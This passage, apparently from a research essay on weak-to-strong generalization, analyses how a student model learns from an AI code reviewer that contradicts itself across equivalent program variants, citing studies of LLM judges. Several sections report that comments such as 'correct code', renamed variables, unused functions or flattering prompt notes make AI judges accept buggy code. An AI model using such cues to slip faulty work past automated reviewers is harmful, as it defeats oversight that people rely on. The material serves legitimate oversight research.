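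Only mixed families connect the two sets. When a reviewer accepts versions 1, 2 and 4 of the temperature function and rejects version 3, the rejected version is a well-labelled neighbour of the three accepted ones. A robust student gives all four versions the same verdict, so it must overturn either the one rejection or the three acceptances. The theorem does not determine which in any single family.

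### Families as separate islands

Lang and colleagues represent the examples as a graph, with a point for each example and a line between neighbours. When neighbours must be exactly equivalent programs, the graph splits into disconnected parts, one for each pair of a specification and a variant family. Any program equivalent to a rewrite of P is also equivalent to P, so no chain of rewrites leads out of P's family.

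Paraphrases preserve meaning less strictly than equivalent rewritings of a program do. Repeated paraphrasing can gradually change a review's meaning, and two reviews of different films might share a vague paraphrase such as "I didn't like it". This can connect reviews that no exact rewriting would connect, but it also makes the label more likely to change.

The islands are a problem even if every wrong verdict is in a mixed family. Suppose 1,000 incorrect programs form 100 families of ten. The reviewer rejects every program in 50 families, and in each of the other 50 it rejects six and accepts four. This gives 200 wrong verdicts, so α is 0.2, and the theorem allows any q below 0.45.

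Of the 800 well-labelled programs, 500 (62.5%) belong to families that the reviewer judged correctly throughout. This subset is too large to be exempt under q, but none of its programs has a badly labelled neighbour. If every large subset had to expand, c therefore could not be above zero, and the theorem would guarantee nothing. Yet a fully robust student that fitted the verdicts as closely as possible would reject all 1,000 programs and correct every mistake.

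The requirement of Wei and colleagues has a similar problem. Sets of examples must grow when their neighbours are added, but a whole family of equivalent programs has no neighbours outside itself, so it does not grow. In an appendix, Lang and colleagues restate a weaker form of the requirement that applies only to badly labelled examples. Their well-labelled neighbours must outnumber them, so in a single family with both right and wrong verdicts, most of the verdicts would have to be right. A family whose verdicts are all wrong fails both versions of the requirement.

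The separation between families of equivalent programs also limits what a student can learn about programs that nobody has reviewed. Lang and colleagues prove a second theorem for examples without pseudolabels, which requires them to have enough labelled neighbours. An unreviewed program has a labelled neighbour if the reviewer has judged another version of it, but no program has one in a family the reviewer never judged.

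### Why the choice of student matters

The theorem can still apply, depending on the hypothesis class, because only subsets that some possible student could produce have to expand. In the example, the troublesome subset contains the 500 programs from families that the weak reviewer judged correctly throughout. It has to expand only if some possible student is right about all 500 and is either wrong or not robust on every correctly labelled program in the mixed families.

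A student that worked like a lookup table, with a separate entry for each family, could do this. But suppose the students had to apply one rule to every program, such as checking whether a loop starts where the specification says it should. Then a student that recognised a bug in one group of families would also recognise the same bug in the other.

Suppose every possible student is fully robust, and any student that correctly judges more than 40% of the well-labelled programs also correctly judges at least three quarters of the mixed families. The well-labelled programs that such a student judges correctly then have neighbours among at least three quarters of the badly labelled ones, which makes c about 0.83. If the student overturns 200 verdicts, the theorem limits its error to about 15%, compared with the reviewer's 20%. Programs in different families are still not neighbours, but the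 way the student judges programs now links the families.

The film-review experiment shows how much this choice can matter. Lang and colleagues also trained a student that only counted the words in each review. It matched the rule's verdicts on every labelled review, but its accuracy on the whole test set was 50.1%, no better than guessing. The SentenceBERT student learned from the same labels and reached 81.8%. The word-counting student was not robust, because replacing "incredible" with "horrible" changed its answer. A student trained to judge code could fail in the same way. If it could tell the four temperature functions apart by their layout, it could learn to accept three and reject one, and the contradiction between those verdicts would not force any correction.

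A similar dispute exists in the theory of contrastive learning, which trains a model without labels to represent altered copies of one input similarly and copies of different inputs differently. Several theorems explain its success by assuming that altered copies of different inputs overlap. *An Augmentation Overlap Theory of Contrastive Learning* (2025), for example, gives guarantees when the graph of overlaps connects all the inputs within a class. Exact program families violate this assumption unless all the programs in a class belong to one family.

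In *Understanding Contrastive Learning Requires Incorporating Inductive Biases*, Saunshi, Ash and colleagues (2022) proved that when there are no overlaps, any guarantee that ignores the type of model is vacuous. In their example, each input is a list of plus and minus ones, and its label depends only on the first few entries. Altering an input shrinks all the later entries by a random factor but keeps their signs. The signs always reveal the original input, so altered copies of different inputs never coincide.

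The researchers found two ways of representing these inputs that both achieved the best possible score on the training objective. One allowed perfect classification, while the other allowed only 50% accuracy, the same as guessing. A simple linear model scored worse than both on the objective but reached 99.5% accuracy. A more flexible neural network scored better than the linear model on the objective but reached only 74.1% accuracy with one training method and 89.5% with another. The linear model did well because its limits ruled out the misleading solutions.

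Contrastive learning has no weak reviewer, so these results don't carry over directly. But they show that learning is possible even when groups of equivalent examples are disconnected, and that any explanation of it has to take the student model into account. For code, the question is whether a language model already trained on many programs represents a bug in a similar way wherever it occurs, which can't be determined from equivalence within a family.

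Shin, Cooper and Sala (2024), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization Through the Data-Centric Lens*, describe what could link the islands. They divide the useful features of an example into easy patterns, which the weak model can use, and hard patterns, which only the strong model can use. Some examples contain both. The weak model labels these overlapping examples fairly reliably using the easy pattern, and the strong model can learn the hard pattern from them. It can then judge examples that contain only the hard pattern, which the weak model labels unreliably.

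The overlap density is the share of examples that contain both the easy and the hard pattern. Shin and colleagues build on the theorem of Lang and colleagues to prove a bound that requires expansion from well-labelled overlapping examples to badly labelled examples with only the hard pattern. In a simulation with very few overlapping examples, the student struggled to learn the hard pattern and sometimes did worse even on the easy one. As the overlap grew, the student's accuracy rose quickly and approached that of a strong model trained on true labels.

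Both models do well on overlapping examples and on examples with only the easy pattern, so the two kinds are hard to tell apart. The researchers' method first sets aside the examples on which the weak model has low confidence and treats them as having only the hard pattern. From the rest, it selects as overlapping those whose numerical representations are most similar to the ones it set aside.

In the temperature function, the hard pattern is a loop that skips a reading it should count. Version 3 adds an easy pattern, the separate line `i = 1`, which leads the reviewer to the bug. The overlap can also come from a different program. Suppose the reviewer rejects a payroll function because it visibly leaves out the first employee. A student that recognises the same fault in both programs could learn from this verdict to reject the temperature function, even if the reviewer accepts all four versions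 of it. No semantics-preserving transformation turns one program into the other, so the link between them depends entirely on how the student represents them.

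## What a student learns from a reviewer who contradicts itself

Suppose for now that a student carries nothing over from one family of equivalent programs to another, and that it must give every member of a family the same answer. It then learns exactly the reviewer's majority verdict in each family.

### The majority verdict in each family

Let p be the probability that a randomly drawn program belongs to a particular family, and let m be the share of that family that the reviewer misjudges. If the student gives the whole family the true label, it disagrees with the reviewer on the misjudged members, which adds pm to its total disagreement. If it gives the whole family the wrong label, it adds p(1 − m). The student that fits the verdicts best chooses the smaller amount. It is therefore right when m is below one half and wrong when m is above one half. Leaving ties aside, and adding up over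 all families,

student's error = total probability of the families with m > ½.

The reviewer's error is the average of m over the families, so it depends on the exact value of m in each family. The student's error depends only on whether m is above or below one half in each family.

*A General Theory of Correct, Incorrect, and Extrinsic Equivariance* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2023) proves a general version for classifiers that must give the same answer when an input is transformed, for example by reflecting an image. In its smallest example, two inputs that the classifier must treat alike have different labels and probabilities of 0.3 and 0.4. The classifier does best by giving both inputs the label of the more probable one, which makes it wrong on the other 0.3. The labels in the paper are correct, so the theorem measures the error caused by treating different things alike, such as a 6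 and a 9 under rotation. When the labels are instead a reviewer's verdicts on equivalent programs, a student that must treat those programs alike has to disagree with the minority verdict, which is an improvement wherever the majority is right.

### Three reviewers with the same error rate

Take 100 equally likely families of incorrect programs and three reviewers, each of whom wrongly accepts 31% of the programs.

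| Reviewer's mistakes | Where they fall | Reviewer's error | Student's disagreement with the reviewer | Student's error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scattered | 31% of the variants in every family | 31% | 31% | 0% |
| Fixed | every variant in 31 families, none in the other 69 | 31% | 0% | 31% |
| Lopsided | 62% of the variants in 50 families, none in the other 50 | 31% | 19% | 50% |

The scattered reviewer is right about most members of every family, so the student rejects all the programs and corrects every mistake. The fixed reviewer never contradicts itself, and the student copies it exactly. The lopsided reviewer contradicts itself, but in 50 families most of its verdicts are wrong. The student resolves each contradiction in favor of the wrong verdict and is less accurate than the reviewer. If training on true labels would give perfect accuracy, the performance gap recovered is 1 for the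 scattered reviewer, 0 for the fixed one and about −0.6 for the lopsided one.

Scattered labelling mistakes harm neural networks less than mistakes concentrated among similar inputs, even when nobody forces the networks to treat similar inputs alike. In *The Resistance to Label Noise in K-NN and CNN*, Drory, Avidan and colleagues (2018) trained image-recognition networks on handwritten digits after changing 20% of the labels. When they changed labels at random, the network reached nearly 100% accuracy. When they changed all the labels within clusters of similar images, accuracy fell to about 80%. One of their examples of a concentrated error is an annotator who labels every poodle as a cat. They found that a network tends to predict the most common label among the training images that resemble the test image.

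Burns and colleagues found the same dependence in language tasks. They made several equally accurate sets of labels with different mistakes, for instance by flipping the labels of random examples or of the longest ones, and the students' results varied widely. In an extreme test, they added a sentence to each question stating the weak model's answer, which made its mistakes trivial to copy. Ordinary training then recovered 0.002 of the performance gap, compared with about 0.2 on the original tasks.

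### The reviewer's error within each family

The previous section applied the theorem of Lang and colleagues to all incorrect programs at once. The theorem also applies when the programs are divided into smaller cells, provided that all examples in a cell have the same true label and the reviewer's error in each cell is strictly between zero and one half. A variant family paired with one specification can serve as a cell.

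All three reviewers meet the requirement across incorrect programs as a whole, because 31% is below one half. Only the scattered reviewer meets it within every family. Missing the lower limit is harmless, because a family without mistakes needs no correction. The upper limit is the same majority condition as before.

Using families as cells also removes the problem of separate islands. If all members of a family are neighbours, then even one correctly labelled member is a neighbour of every incorrectly labelled one, and c can be as close to 1 as we like. The student that best fits the scattered reviewer then has an error of at most about 15.5% in each family. If that student gives the whole family one answer, it is wrong about either all of it or none of it, so the bound means its error must be zero.

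The student can correct the reviewer's mistakes here only because the reviewer is inconsistent, although consistency is normally a virtue. Suppose a team tries to improve the scattered reviewer by converting every program to a standard layout before review, so that all variants receive the same verdict. If the standard layout is no easier to judge than the others, the reviewer will misjudge every variant in about 31 families. Its error rate stays at 31%, but the student's rises from 0% to about 31%. The student itself must still answer consistently.

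### How many verdicts each family needs

A reviewer will usually judge only a few members of a large family. Suppose it judges some variants drawn at random, and the student adopts the majority verdict among them. The student's expected error is then:

| Verdicts per family | Scattered | Fixed | Lopsided |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 31% | 31% | 31% |
| 3 | 23% | 31% | 34% |
| 9 | 11% | 31% | 39% |
| all variants | 0% | 31% | 50% |

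If the reviewer gives only one verdict per family, a consistent student corrects none of the reviewer's mistakes. This may explain why Burns and colleagues saw no improvement from a consistency penalty on the language tasks they tried. They had the strong model rephrase its inputs and penalised it for answering the original and rephrased versions differently. Their description suggests that the supervisor labelled only the originals, in which case the student had no contradictory labels to resolve. They also did not fully tune the method.

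Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) analysed a similar problem in *On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning*, which concerns language models that train on the most common of their own answers. For questions with two possible answers, they separate cases where the model is more likely to give the wrong answer from cases where a sample's majority is unrepresentative by chance. If the model gives the right answer with probability ½ + γ, the majority of n answers is wrong with probability at most exp(−2nγ²). For the scattered reviewer, γ is 0.19, so 65 verdicts per family are enough to keep the student's error below 1%. If the model is right with probability ½ − γ, a wrong majority becomes almost certain as n grows, and without outside supervision there is no way to distinguish a decisive wrong majority from a decisive right one.

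*Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?* (2026) shows how often an AI judge can repeat its mistakes. The model GPT-OSS-120B judged each of a set of yes-or-no criteria for coding work nine times. On 80.2% of the criteria it was right more than half the time, and for these the majority of seven votes was right in 99.6% of cases. On the other 19.8%, a single vote was right 10.5% of the time and the majority of nine was never right. The majority of nine had to be wrong on these criteria because the same nine votes were used to group them. The 10.5% is more informative because it means the judge usually repeated its mistakes. But the judge read the same text each time, so the experiment does not show whether a rewritten version would have changed its verdicts.

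Two verdicts per family are enough to tell our three reviewers apart if the true labels are known. The chance of misjudging both of two random variants is 9.6% for the reviewer with scattered mistakes, 31% for the one with fixed mistakes and 19.2% for the one with lopsided mistakes. *Two Calls, Two Moments, and the Vote-Accuracy Curve of Repeated LLM Inference* (2026) uses the same kind of measurement to set limits on what majority voting can gain. A single verdict per example reveals much less. In *When Can Voting Help, Hurt, or Change Course?*, Liu (2026) constructs five populations of questions. One vote is right 75% of the time in each, but as votes are added, accuracy stays constant in one population, falls quickly in another, rises slowly in a third and changes direction in the other two.

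### Students that average or only partly agree with themselves

Many models produce a probability instead of a yes or no. Count the verdict "correct" as 1 and "incorrect" as 0, and suppose the student minimises its squared distance from the verdicts while giving each family a single number. The best number is the share of the family that the reviewer accepts. For a family of incorrect programs this share is m, and the right answer is 0. The reviewer's mean squared error is then m, the student's is m², and the mean squared distance between them is m(1 − m). Because

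m² = m − m(1 − m),

the student improves on the reviewer by exactly the amount of their disagreement.

The student's squared error is 9.6% for scattered mistakes, 31% for fixed ones and 19.2% for lopsided ones. By this measure, the lopsided reviewer's student is better than the reviewer, even though half the student's decisions are wrong if any answer above 0.5 counts as acceptance. In the misjudged families the student answers 0.62, which is on the wrong side of 0.5 but closer to the truth than the reviewer's 1s. Two teams could therefore disagree about whether the same student is an improvement or a failure, depending on which measure they use.

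Xu, Yao and colleagues (2025), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization via Bregman Bias-Variance Decomposition*, prove a more general inequality with the same structure. It bounds the student's error by the teacher's error, minus the disagreement between the two, plus a remainder that is zero when the student matches the average of the teachers that could have produced it. They average over possible teachers, whereas the calculation above averages over variants. For cross-entropy, a common training objective, they favour students that make more confident predictions. Confidence would not help a student of the lopsided reviewer, because moving 0.62 towards 1 makes the answer worse.

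A student may also be only partly consistent. Suppose it memorises the reviewer's verdict on 20% of the programs in each family and follows the majority verdict on the rest. With the scattered reviewer, its error is 6.2%, compared with 0% for a fully consistent student. With the lopsided reviewer, its error is 46.2%, compared with 50% for a fully consistent student, because some of the memorised verdicts are right where the majority is wrong.

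More variants may not remove mistakes that the student shares with its reviewer. In the linear models that *Discrepancies are Virtue* (2025) analyses, the student inherits the teacher's random error in the features that both models use, and adding pseudolabels does not reduce that error. If a loop layout misleads the student and the reviewer in the same way, the student may keep the reviewer's mistake on that layout however many variants it sees.

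### Choosing reviewers by what the student inherits

These calculations suggest that the most accurate reviewer isn't necessarily the best teacher. A fully consistent student makes no mistakes after learning from the scattered reviewer. If it instead learns from a more accurate reviewer, which is wrong only 20% of the time but misjudges every program in the same 20 families, it is wrong about 20% of programs.

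Li and Cai (2026), in *Accuracy Is Not Value*, develop a general theory of this choice for students that learn by a linear rule, using squared error as the measure. In the simplest version, the student inherits the part of each supervisor's error that it can represent and filters out the rest. In one example, two groups of supervisors both have an average squared error of 5, but the student's error is 3 with one group and 6 with the other.

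The averaging student fits this theory exactly. It must give the same answer for every program in a family, so it learns the reviewer's average error in each family but not the variation around that average.

A common way to combine several supervisors is to choose the weights that give their combined predictions the smallest error. Li and Cai prove that this can be arbitrarily worse than the best weighting, measured by the part of the student's error that better weights could reduce. It may give almost no weight to a supervisor whose large errors the student would have filtered out.

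Unlabelled data is not enough to make the choice. Suppose a reviewer accepts 31% of the variants in every family. If the programs are incorrect, this is the scattered reviewer, and the student ends up right about every program. If the programs are correct, the same verdicts are wrong 69% of the time, and the student ends up wrong about every program. Li and Cai construct a similar pair of situations with identical unlabelled data, where training on one supervisor's labels helps in one and does harm in the other.

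A small set of true labels, called anchors, can resolve the ambiguity. The expected loss from choosing poor weights shrinks in proportion to the number of anchors. The number needed depends on how many supervisors there are and how their predictions differ, but not on the size of the student's representation. For code, anchors could come from programs that somebody has checked thoroughly against their specifications.

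The theory covers ordinary fine-tuning of a language model only where a linear approximation holds, and all the experiments use synthetic data. In one of them, the rank correlation between a supervisor's accuracy and its value to the student was 0.70 when the supervisor's errors had no particular structure and 0.34 when they did. Evidence from real models is more limited. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) tested 12 pairs of weak and strong language models on 15 tasks to see whether similarity between supervisor and student predicts the student's gain. Li and Cai cite it as evidence that the gain depends on both accuracy and how well the two models complement each other.

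### Learning across different families

The majority rule so far applies to each family separately, but a language model can recognise the same bug in unrelated programs. If the student has to judge every instance of a bug the same way, its verdict follows the reviewer's majority verdict across all families with that bug.

Such a student can learn even from the fixed reviewer. If all 100 families contain a loop that skips the first item, the reviewer rejects 69 of them, and the student learns to reject all 100. If the 31 misjudged families are the only ones with a certain bug, the reviewer accepts every family with that bug, and the student's error stays at 31%. Grouping can also increase the error. If 60 families share a bug, including the 31 that the reviewer misjudges, the reviewer accepts a narrow majority of the 60 and the student accepts all of them, which raises the error from 31%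 to 60%.

The student's earlier training may also supply what the verdicts lack, as Burns and colleagues suggested. *On the Mechanisms of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Moniri and Hassani, 2025) proves that, in a simple nonlinear model, a student can learn a task's easy features from its teacher and draw on its own pre-training for hard features that the teacher cannot capture.

### Which variants count, and how much

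The majority verdict depends on how often each variant appears in the training data. If the four versions of the temperature function appear equally often, the student accepts the function, because the reviewer accepts three of them. If version 3, the only one the reviewer rejects, makes up 60% of the copies, the student rejects the function, even though the reviewer's verdicts are the same.

An automatic rewriting tool can set these weights by accident. If it generates 1,000 renamed copies of the for-loop version and ten of the while-loop version, the verdicts on the for-loop copies will decide the majority verdict. One could instead give each loop type equal total weight, or weight variants by how often programmers write them. The fact that the programs are equivalent gives no reason to prefer one weighting over another.

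### When a rewrite only makes the reviewer stricter

The three reviewers above judged only incorrect programs. A rewrite that made a reviewer reject everything would bring its error on those programs down to 0% and raise its error on correct programs to 100%. The psychology of perception has a standard way to separate such a change from a real improvement, which *LLMs as Signal Detectors* (2026) applies to language models. Sensitivity measures how well a judge distinguishes two kinds of case, while the criterion is the threshold at which it says yes. In the simplest version,

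d′ = z(share of correct programs accepted) − z(share of incorrect programs accepted),

where d′ is sensitivity and z converts a share into a position on the standard normal curve. A judge that accepts both kinds equally often has a d′ of 0.

Moon, Hwang and colleagues (2025), in *Don't Judge Code by Its Cover*, measured how language models' verdicts shift when a program's appearance changes without affecting its behaviour. For each of five programming languages, they paired each of 200 contest problems with one correct and one incorrect solution. The table shows two of their results for Python, with d′ calculated from the accuracies.

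| Judge | Version of the program | Accuracy on correct programs | Accuracy on incorrect programs | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini-2.0-Flash | original | 79.7% | 63.5% | 1.18 |
| Gemini-2.0-Flash | variables renamed to 24 random letters | 84.3% | 51.8% | 1.05 |
| GPT-4o | original | 84.7% | 63.1% | 1.36 |
| GPT-4o | comments that misdescribe the task | 60.5% | 82.5% | 1.20 |

Random names made Gemini more lenient, while misleading comments made GPT-4o stricter. A test on buggy programs alone would have suggested that the comments helped GPT-4o find bugs. In both cases the judge became slightly worse at telling correct programs from incorrect ones. Adding unused code had a similar effect to renaming: with eight functions that the program never called, Gemini's accuracy rose to 89.3% on correct programs and fell to 46.7% on incorrect ones. These models are now old, so the sizes of the shifts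 may not apply to current ones.

Instructions can also shift a reviewer's threshold for accepting code. In *Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?* (2026), asking GPT-4o to explain its verdicts reduced its false acceptances on MBPP, a set of short Python exercises, from 19 to 0, while its false rejections rose from 184 to 451.

A change in strictness alone can still help or harm a student, because the majority rule has a threshold at one half. Suppose a reviewer accepts 60% of the variants in every incorrect family and 80% in every correct one. The student then accepts every family. Writing the variants in a style that makes the reviewer stricter might lower these shares to 38% and 61%, and the student would judge every family correctly. A further shift of the same size would lower them to 20% and 40%, and the student would reject every family. The reviewer's sensitivity is the same in all three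 cases. Finding the useful level of strictness requires true labels for both correct and incorrect programs.

This example also assumes that the reviewer treats all families of each kind alike. The averages that Moon and colleagues report could come from a few contradictory verdicts in every family, or from a complete reversal in some families and no change in the rest. Distinguishing these cases requires comparing the verdicts on different versions of the same program.

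## Do language-model reviewers change their verdict between equivalent programs?

Language models often give different verdicts on equivalent programs. But a model can also change its verdict when asked about the same program twice, and few experiments have separated the two effects. The most direct experiment concerns correct programs that a model begins to reject after a rewrite, but a student mainly needs help with buggy programs that its reviewer accepts.

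### Correct functions rejected after a rewrite

Crupi and colleagues wanted to know whether their judges understood the code they accepted or had just been lucky. They took 332 functions, 236 in Java and 96 in Python, that had passed their tests and that both GPT-4-turbo and GPT-3.5-turbo had called correct. From each function they made a mutant, in which an automatic tool planted a small fault, and an equivalent version, which they wrote by hand using one of six transformations. Five of these are also among the six that Rabin and colleagues used, and the sixth swaps the branches of an if statement, as in version 2 of the temperature function.

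They tried the transformations in a fixed order, starting with changing a loop and ending with inserting a statement that has no effect, and used the first one that applied, so the mix of transformations differed between the languages. Changing a loop produced 25% of the Java versions but only 3% of the Python ones. In Python, the most common change was swapping two statements.

A reviewer who understood the originals should accept every equivalent version and reject every mutant. Both models rejected at least 88% of the mutants, and GPT-4-turbo rejected 97% of the Python ones. But they also rejected many of the equivalent versions:

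| Judge | Equivalent Java versions rejected | Equivalent Python versions rejected |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4-turbo | 21% | 36% |
| GPT-3.5-turbo | 46% | 54% |

All these reversals go from a right verdict to a wrong one on correct code. The researchers started only from functions that both models had rightly accepted, so no rewrite could turn a wrong verdict into a right one. They also had each mutant judged in only one form, so the experiment contains no families of equivalent buggy programs.

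The mutants were also much easier to reject than ordinary wrong code, as GPT-4-turbo's verdicts on the whole collection show:

| Functions | Accepted in Java | Accepted in Python |
|---|---|---|
| correct | 72% | 46% |
| wrong | 50% | 35% |

GPT-4-turbo accepted half of the wrong functions in Java, but in Python it accepted fewer of both the correct and the wrong functions. Its sensitivity, d′, was about 0.6 in Java and 0.3 in Python. The same calculation gives about 2.2 for the selected Python functions and their mutants. The selection explains part of this gap, since functions that two models accept are probably easy to read. Randomly planted faults can also be crude, and some mutants may not be faulty.

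The team examined 15 false acceptances by each of its eight judges to find their causes. In 37% of cases, the judge missed a bug, such as the absence of a null check that the description required. In 32%, the judge lacked the information that the function had to use certain other parts of the project, and in 27% the description was ambiguous. Rewriting the function neither supplies the missing information nor clarifies the description, so it could plausibly reverse only the false acceptances caused by missed bugs.

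GPT-4-turbo rejected 47% of the human-written Java functions, all of which passed their tests, compared with 28% of all correct Java functions. Crupi and colleagues suggest that this is because human code looks less natural to a language model. But the correct functions written by models probably came from the easier problems, which would also make them easier to judge.

### Verdicts that change without a rewrite

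Language models usually choose their words partly at random, so a model can accept a program in one run and reject it in the next. Suppose it accepts version 1 of a program with probability a₁ and version 2 with probability a₂. Two runs on version 1 disagree with probability 2a₁(1 − a₁), and two runs on version 2 with probability 2a₂(1 − a₂). If the model judges each version once, the two verdicts disagree with probability a₁(1 − a₂) + a₂(1 − a₁). Some algebra then gives

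disagreement between versions − average disagreement within a version = (a₁ − a₂)².

If the model accepts each version 60% of the time, its verdicts on the two versions disagree 48% of the time. Two verdicts on the same version disagree just as often, so the rewrite has had no effect. If the model accepts one version 90% of the time and the other 30% of the time, verdicts on different versions disagree 66% of the time, while two verdicts on the same version disagree 30% of the time on average. The rewrite accounts for the difference of 36 percentage points.

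This baseline also matters for training, because rewriting the program would add nothing when a₁ and a₂ are equal. A team could collect the same contradictory verdicts by submitting one version repeatedly.

Crupi and colleagues report no second run on the unchanged functions, so randomness could explain anywhere from none to all of the reversals. The problem is worse because they selected functions the model had already accepted, and it may have accepted some of those by chance. GPT-4-turbo accepted 72% of correct Java functions. If it accepted each of them with probability 0.72, a second run on the accepted ones would reject 28% without any rewriting. If it always accepted the same 72%, a second run would reject none. The observed rejection rate after rewriting was 21%. For Python, the range is 0% to 54% and the observed rate was 36%.

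In *Bias in the Loop*, Zhao, Esmaeili and Fard (2026) measured such a baseline for a related task. They showed each judge a programming problem with two answers, one right and one wrong, and asked which was better. They then asked again in a fresh session and counted how often the judge made the same choice. The answers in the 5,352 pairs were programs, repairs of faulty programs, or tests.

| Judge | Same choice between programs | Same choice between repairs | Same choice between tests |
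|---|---|---|---|
| GPT | 85% | 93% | 70% |
| Qwen3-4B | 84% | 91% | 71% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-3B | 59% | 66% | 50% |

The smallest judge, Qwen2.5-Coder-3B, was close to guessing, since tossing a coin would give the same choice 50% of the time. Qwen3-4B looks as stable as GPT, but it gave a usable answer in only 44% of cases.

When GPT chose between programs, it repeated its choice on 93% of the easy problems and 78% of the hard ones, those that many strong models get wrong. Subtle bugs are likely to be hard in this sense, so an experiment that counts reversals on them without a second identical run could mistake a good deal of randomness for an effect of rewriting.

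In their main experiment, Zhao and colleagues added short notes about the two answers to the judge's instructions and measured how its choice changed. They did not rewrite any code, so the results are not direct evidence about variant families, but they do show that a stable verdict need not come from careful reading. In one test, the note described the first answer's tone as confident and constructive and the second's as hesitant. Qwen2.5-Coder-3B then picked the correct program 93% of the time when it came first and 8% of the time when it came second, compared with 61% and 44% without the note. The note also raised the judge's agreement with itself from 59% to 86%.

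GPT was more robust, but its accuracy on tests still fell from 77% to 61% when a note credited the first answer with rich formatting and engaging trivia, even though the first answer was always the correct one. A cue inside a program could have a similar effect across all its rewritten versions. For example, if every version keeps the same reassuring comment, the reviewer may accept them all.

Newer models' verdicts also vary randomly between runs. In *Securing AI-Generated Code* (2026), several Claude models, including Opus 4.8 and Sonnet 5, gave security verdicts in ten runs on each of 26 prompts. On average, 81% of the runs on a prompt agreed with the most common verdict, and the verdicts were unanimous on only about eight prompts. Some of this variation may come from differences in the generated code rather than in the judgement.

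The instructions also have to stay the same in both runs. *Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?* lists small prompt changes that could shift a model's threshold for accepting code, such as using different symbols to separate the requirements from the program.

### Names, comments and unused functions

Moon and colleagues studied buggy programs as well as correct ones. They took human solutions to beginners' contest problems in C++, Python, Java, JavaScript and Go, and first removed all comments. Six language models then judged each program in its original form and after each of six changes. The table shows the average change, in percentage points, in the share of programs accepted across all models and languages.

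| Change to the program | Correct programs accepted | Incorrect programs accepted |
|---|---|---|
| a comment reading "correct code" | +17.0 | +15.5 |
| a comment saying that an expert wrote it | 0.0 | +0.4 |
| variables renamed to 24 random letters | +1.9 | +4.9 |
| one function that the program never calls | −1.4 | +1.4 |
| a comment saying that a beginner wrote it | −6.7 | −4.4 |
| comments that misdescribe the task | −21.2 | −9.5 |

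For incorrect programs, a plus sign means that the judges moved from right verdicts to wrong ones, and a minus sign means the reverse.

Self-praise had the largest effect on buggy code, making every model more lenient in every language. The share of incorrect programs accepted rose by 11 percentage points for GPT-4o and by about 25 for Llama-3.1-8B, the smallest model. Claiming that an expert had written the code had almost no effect on average. It made GPT-4o slightly more lenient, but Claude-3.5-Sonnet and Llama-3.1-70B slightly stricter.

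Renaming raised the judges' acceptance rate more for incorrect programs than for correct ones, so it made the judges less accurate overall. Claude-3.5-Sonnet was the most affected, with its acceptance rate for incorrect programs rising by 10 percentage points. Name length also mattered, at least for Gemini-2.0-Flash on Python. One-letter names made it stricter than the original names did, while names of two or more random letters made it more lenient, increasingly so as they got longer.

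The models' written reasoning suggests that comments and variable names affect the judge differently. In one buggy program that the judge had originally rejected, adding a comment with "correct code" or a claim of expertise left the reasoning sound, but the judge still reached the wrong verdict. Renaming the variables led to mistakes in the reasoning. In another example, the judge treated an inaccurate comment on a correct program as true and cited it as a reason for rejection.

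Moon and colleagues also asked Gemini to write test cases before judging, though not to run them. For Python programs, misleading comments then lowered its accuracy on correct programs by 3 points instead of 11. The effect of renaming on incorrect programs fell less, from 12 points to 7. Writing the tests also lowered Gemini's overall accuracy on the unaltered programs from about 72% to 67%.

The position of a change may matter as much as its type. Adding an unused function leaves the working code untouched, whereas renaming can alter almost every line. *Consistent or Sensitive?* (2026) found that tools that revise code in response to a reviewer's comment were most sensitive to equivalent rewrites in or near the code the comment referred to.

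### From average shifts to mixed families

Moon and colleagues did not subtract random variation, but this matters less for their results than for those of Crupi and colleagues. Randomness changes individual verdicts in both directions, so it has little effect on the total share of programs accepted. Moon and colleagues also used the models' most predictable settings and averaged three runs for those that still varied. The two Llama models always gave the same answer to the same text, so any change in their verdicts came from the altered program. A shift of ten or twenty points is therefore unlikely to be noise.

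A change in the total also gives a minimum number of mixed families. Gemini rejected 63.5% of the 200 incorrect Python programs in their original form and 51.8% after renaming, so it judged at least 11.7% of them, about 23 programs, correctly before renaming and incorrectly after. GPT-4o rejected 63.1% of the incorrect Python programs originally and 82.5% with the misleading comments, so its verdict went from wrong to right on at least 19.4%, or about 39 programs.

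The totals barely limit how high the number could be. In the Gemini example, up to 48% of the programs could have gone from a right verdict to a wrong one while 36.5% went the other way. The share of mixed families could be anywhere from 12% to 85%. Similarly, expert comments might reverse many verdicts in both directions and leave the average unchanged.

The two examples would also affect a student's training data differently. After renaming, Gemini wrongly accepted about 48% of the buggy programs instead of 36.5%, so the renamed copies would have added a larger share of wrong verdicts than the originals did. The misleading comments led GPT-4o to reject many buggy programs, but they also made it stricter with correct ones.

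### Buggy refactorings and a second identical run

Moon and colleagues published only the averages of their repeated runs. Only one of these experiments allows a comparison, on faulty code, between the verdicts that change after a rewrite and those that change in a second identical run. In *Foundation Models as Oracles for Refactoring Correctness Detection*, Gheyi, Melo and colleagues (2026) collected 226 mistakes by tools meant to reorganise Java code automatically without changing its behaviour. In 185 cases the new program did not compile, and in the other 41 it ran but behaved differently.

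In one of these cases, the original program read the first item of a list only if a condition was true. The tool moved this code into a new function that took the first item as an input. Java works out a function's inputs before calling it, so the new program read the item even when the condition was false, and crashed when the list was empty.

The researchers showed each model the original and the reorganised program and asked whether the new one compiled and behaved the same way. They repeated this five times. They then added one harmless element to each original program, such as a comment, an unused variable or an unused class, and asked once more. The counts below follow from their published accuracies and lists of errors.

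| Model | What changed after the first run | Wrong to right | Right to wrong | Total changed, out of 226 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | nothing | 4 | 2 | 6 |
| GPT-5.4 | harmless addition | 4 | 3 | 7 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | nothing | 12 | 23 | 35 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | harmless addition | 22 | 23 | 45 |

GPT-5.4, a model from March 2026, got 14 cases wrong in its first run. It corrected four of them after the harmless addition, and also four when rerun on exactly the same text. These results provide almost no evidence that the additions had any effect beyond ordinary randomness.

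GPT-OSS-20B, a smaller model that can run on a desktop computer, corrected ten more cases after the additions than in the second identical run. But that second run was the weakest of the model's five, and a difference this large could easily arise by chance. The researchers also judged the altered programs only once, so they could not measure how much those judgments vary by chance.

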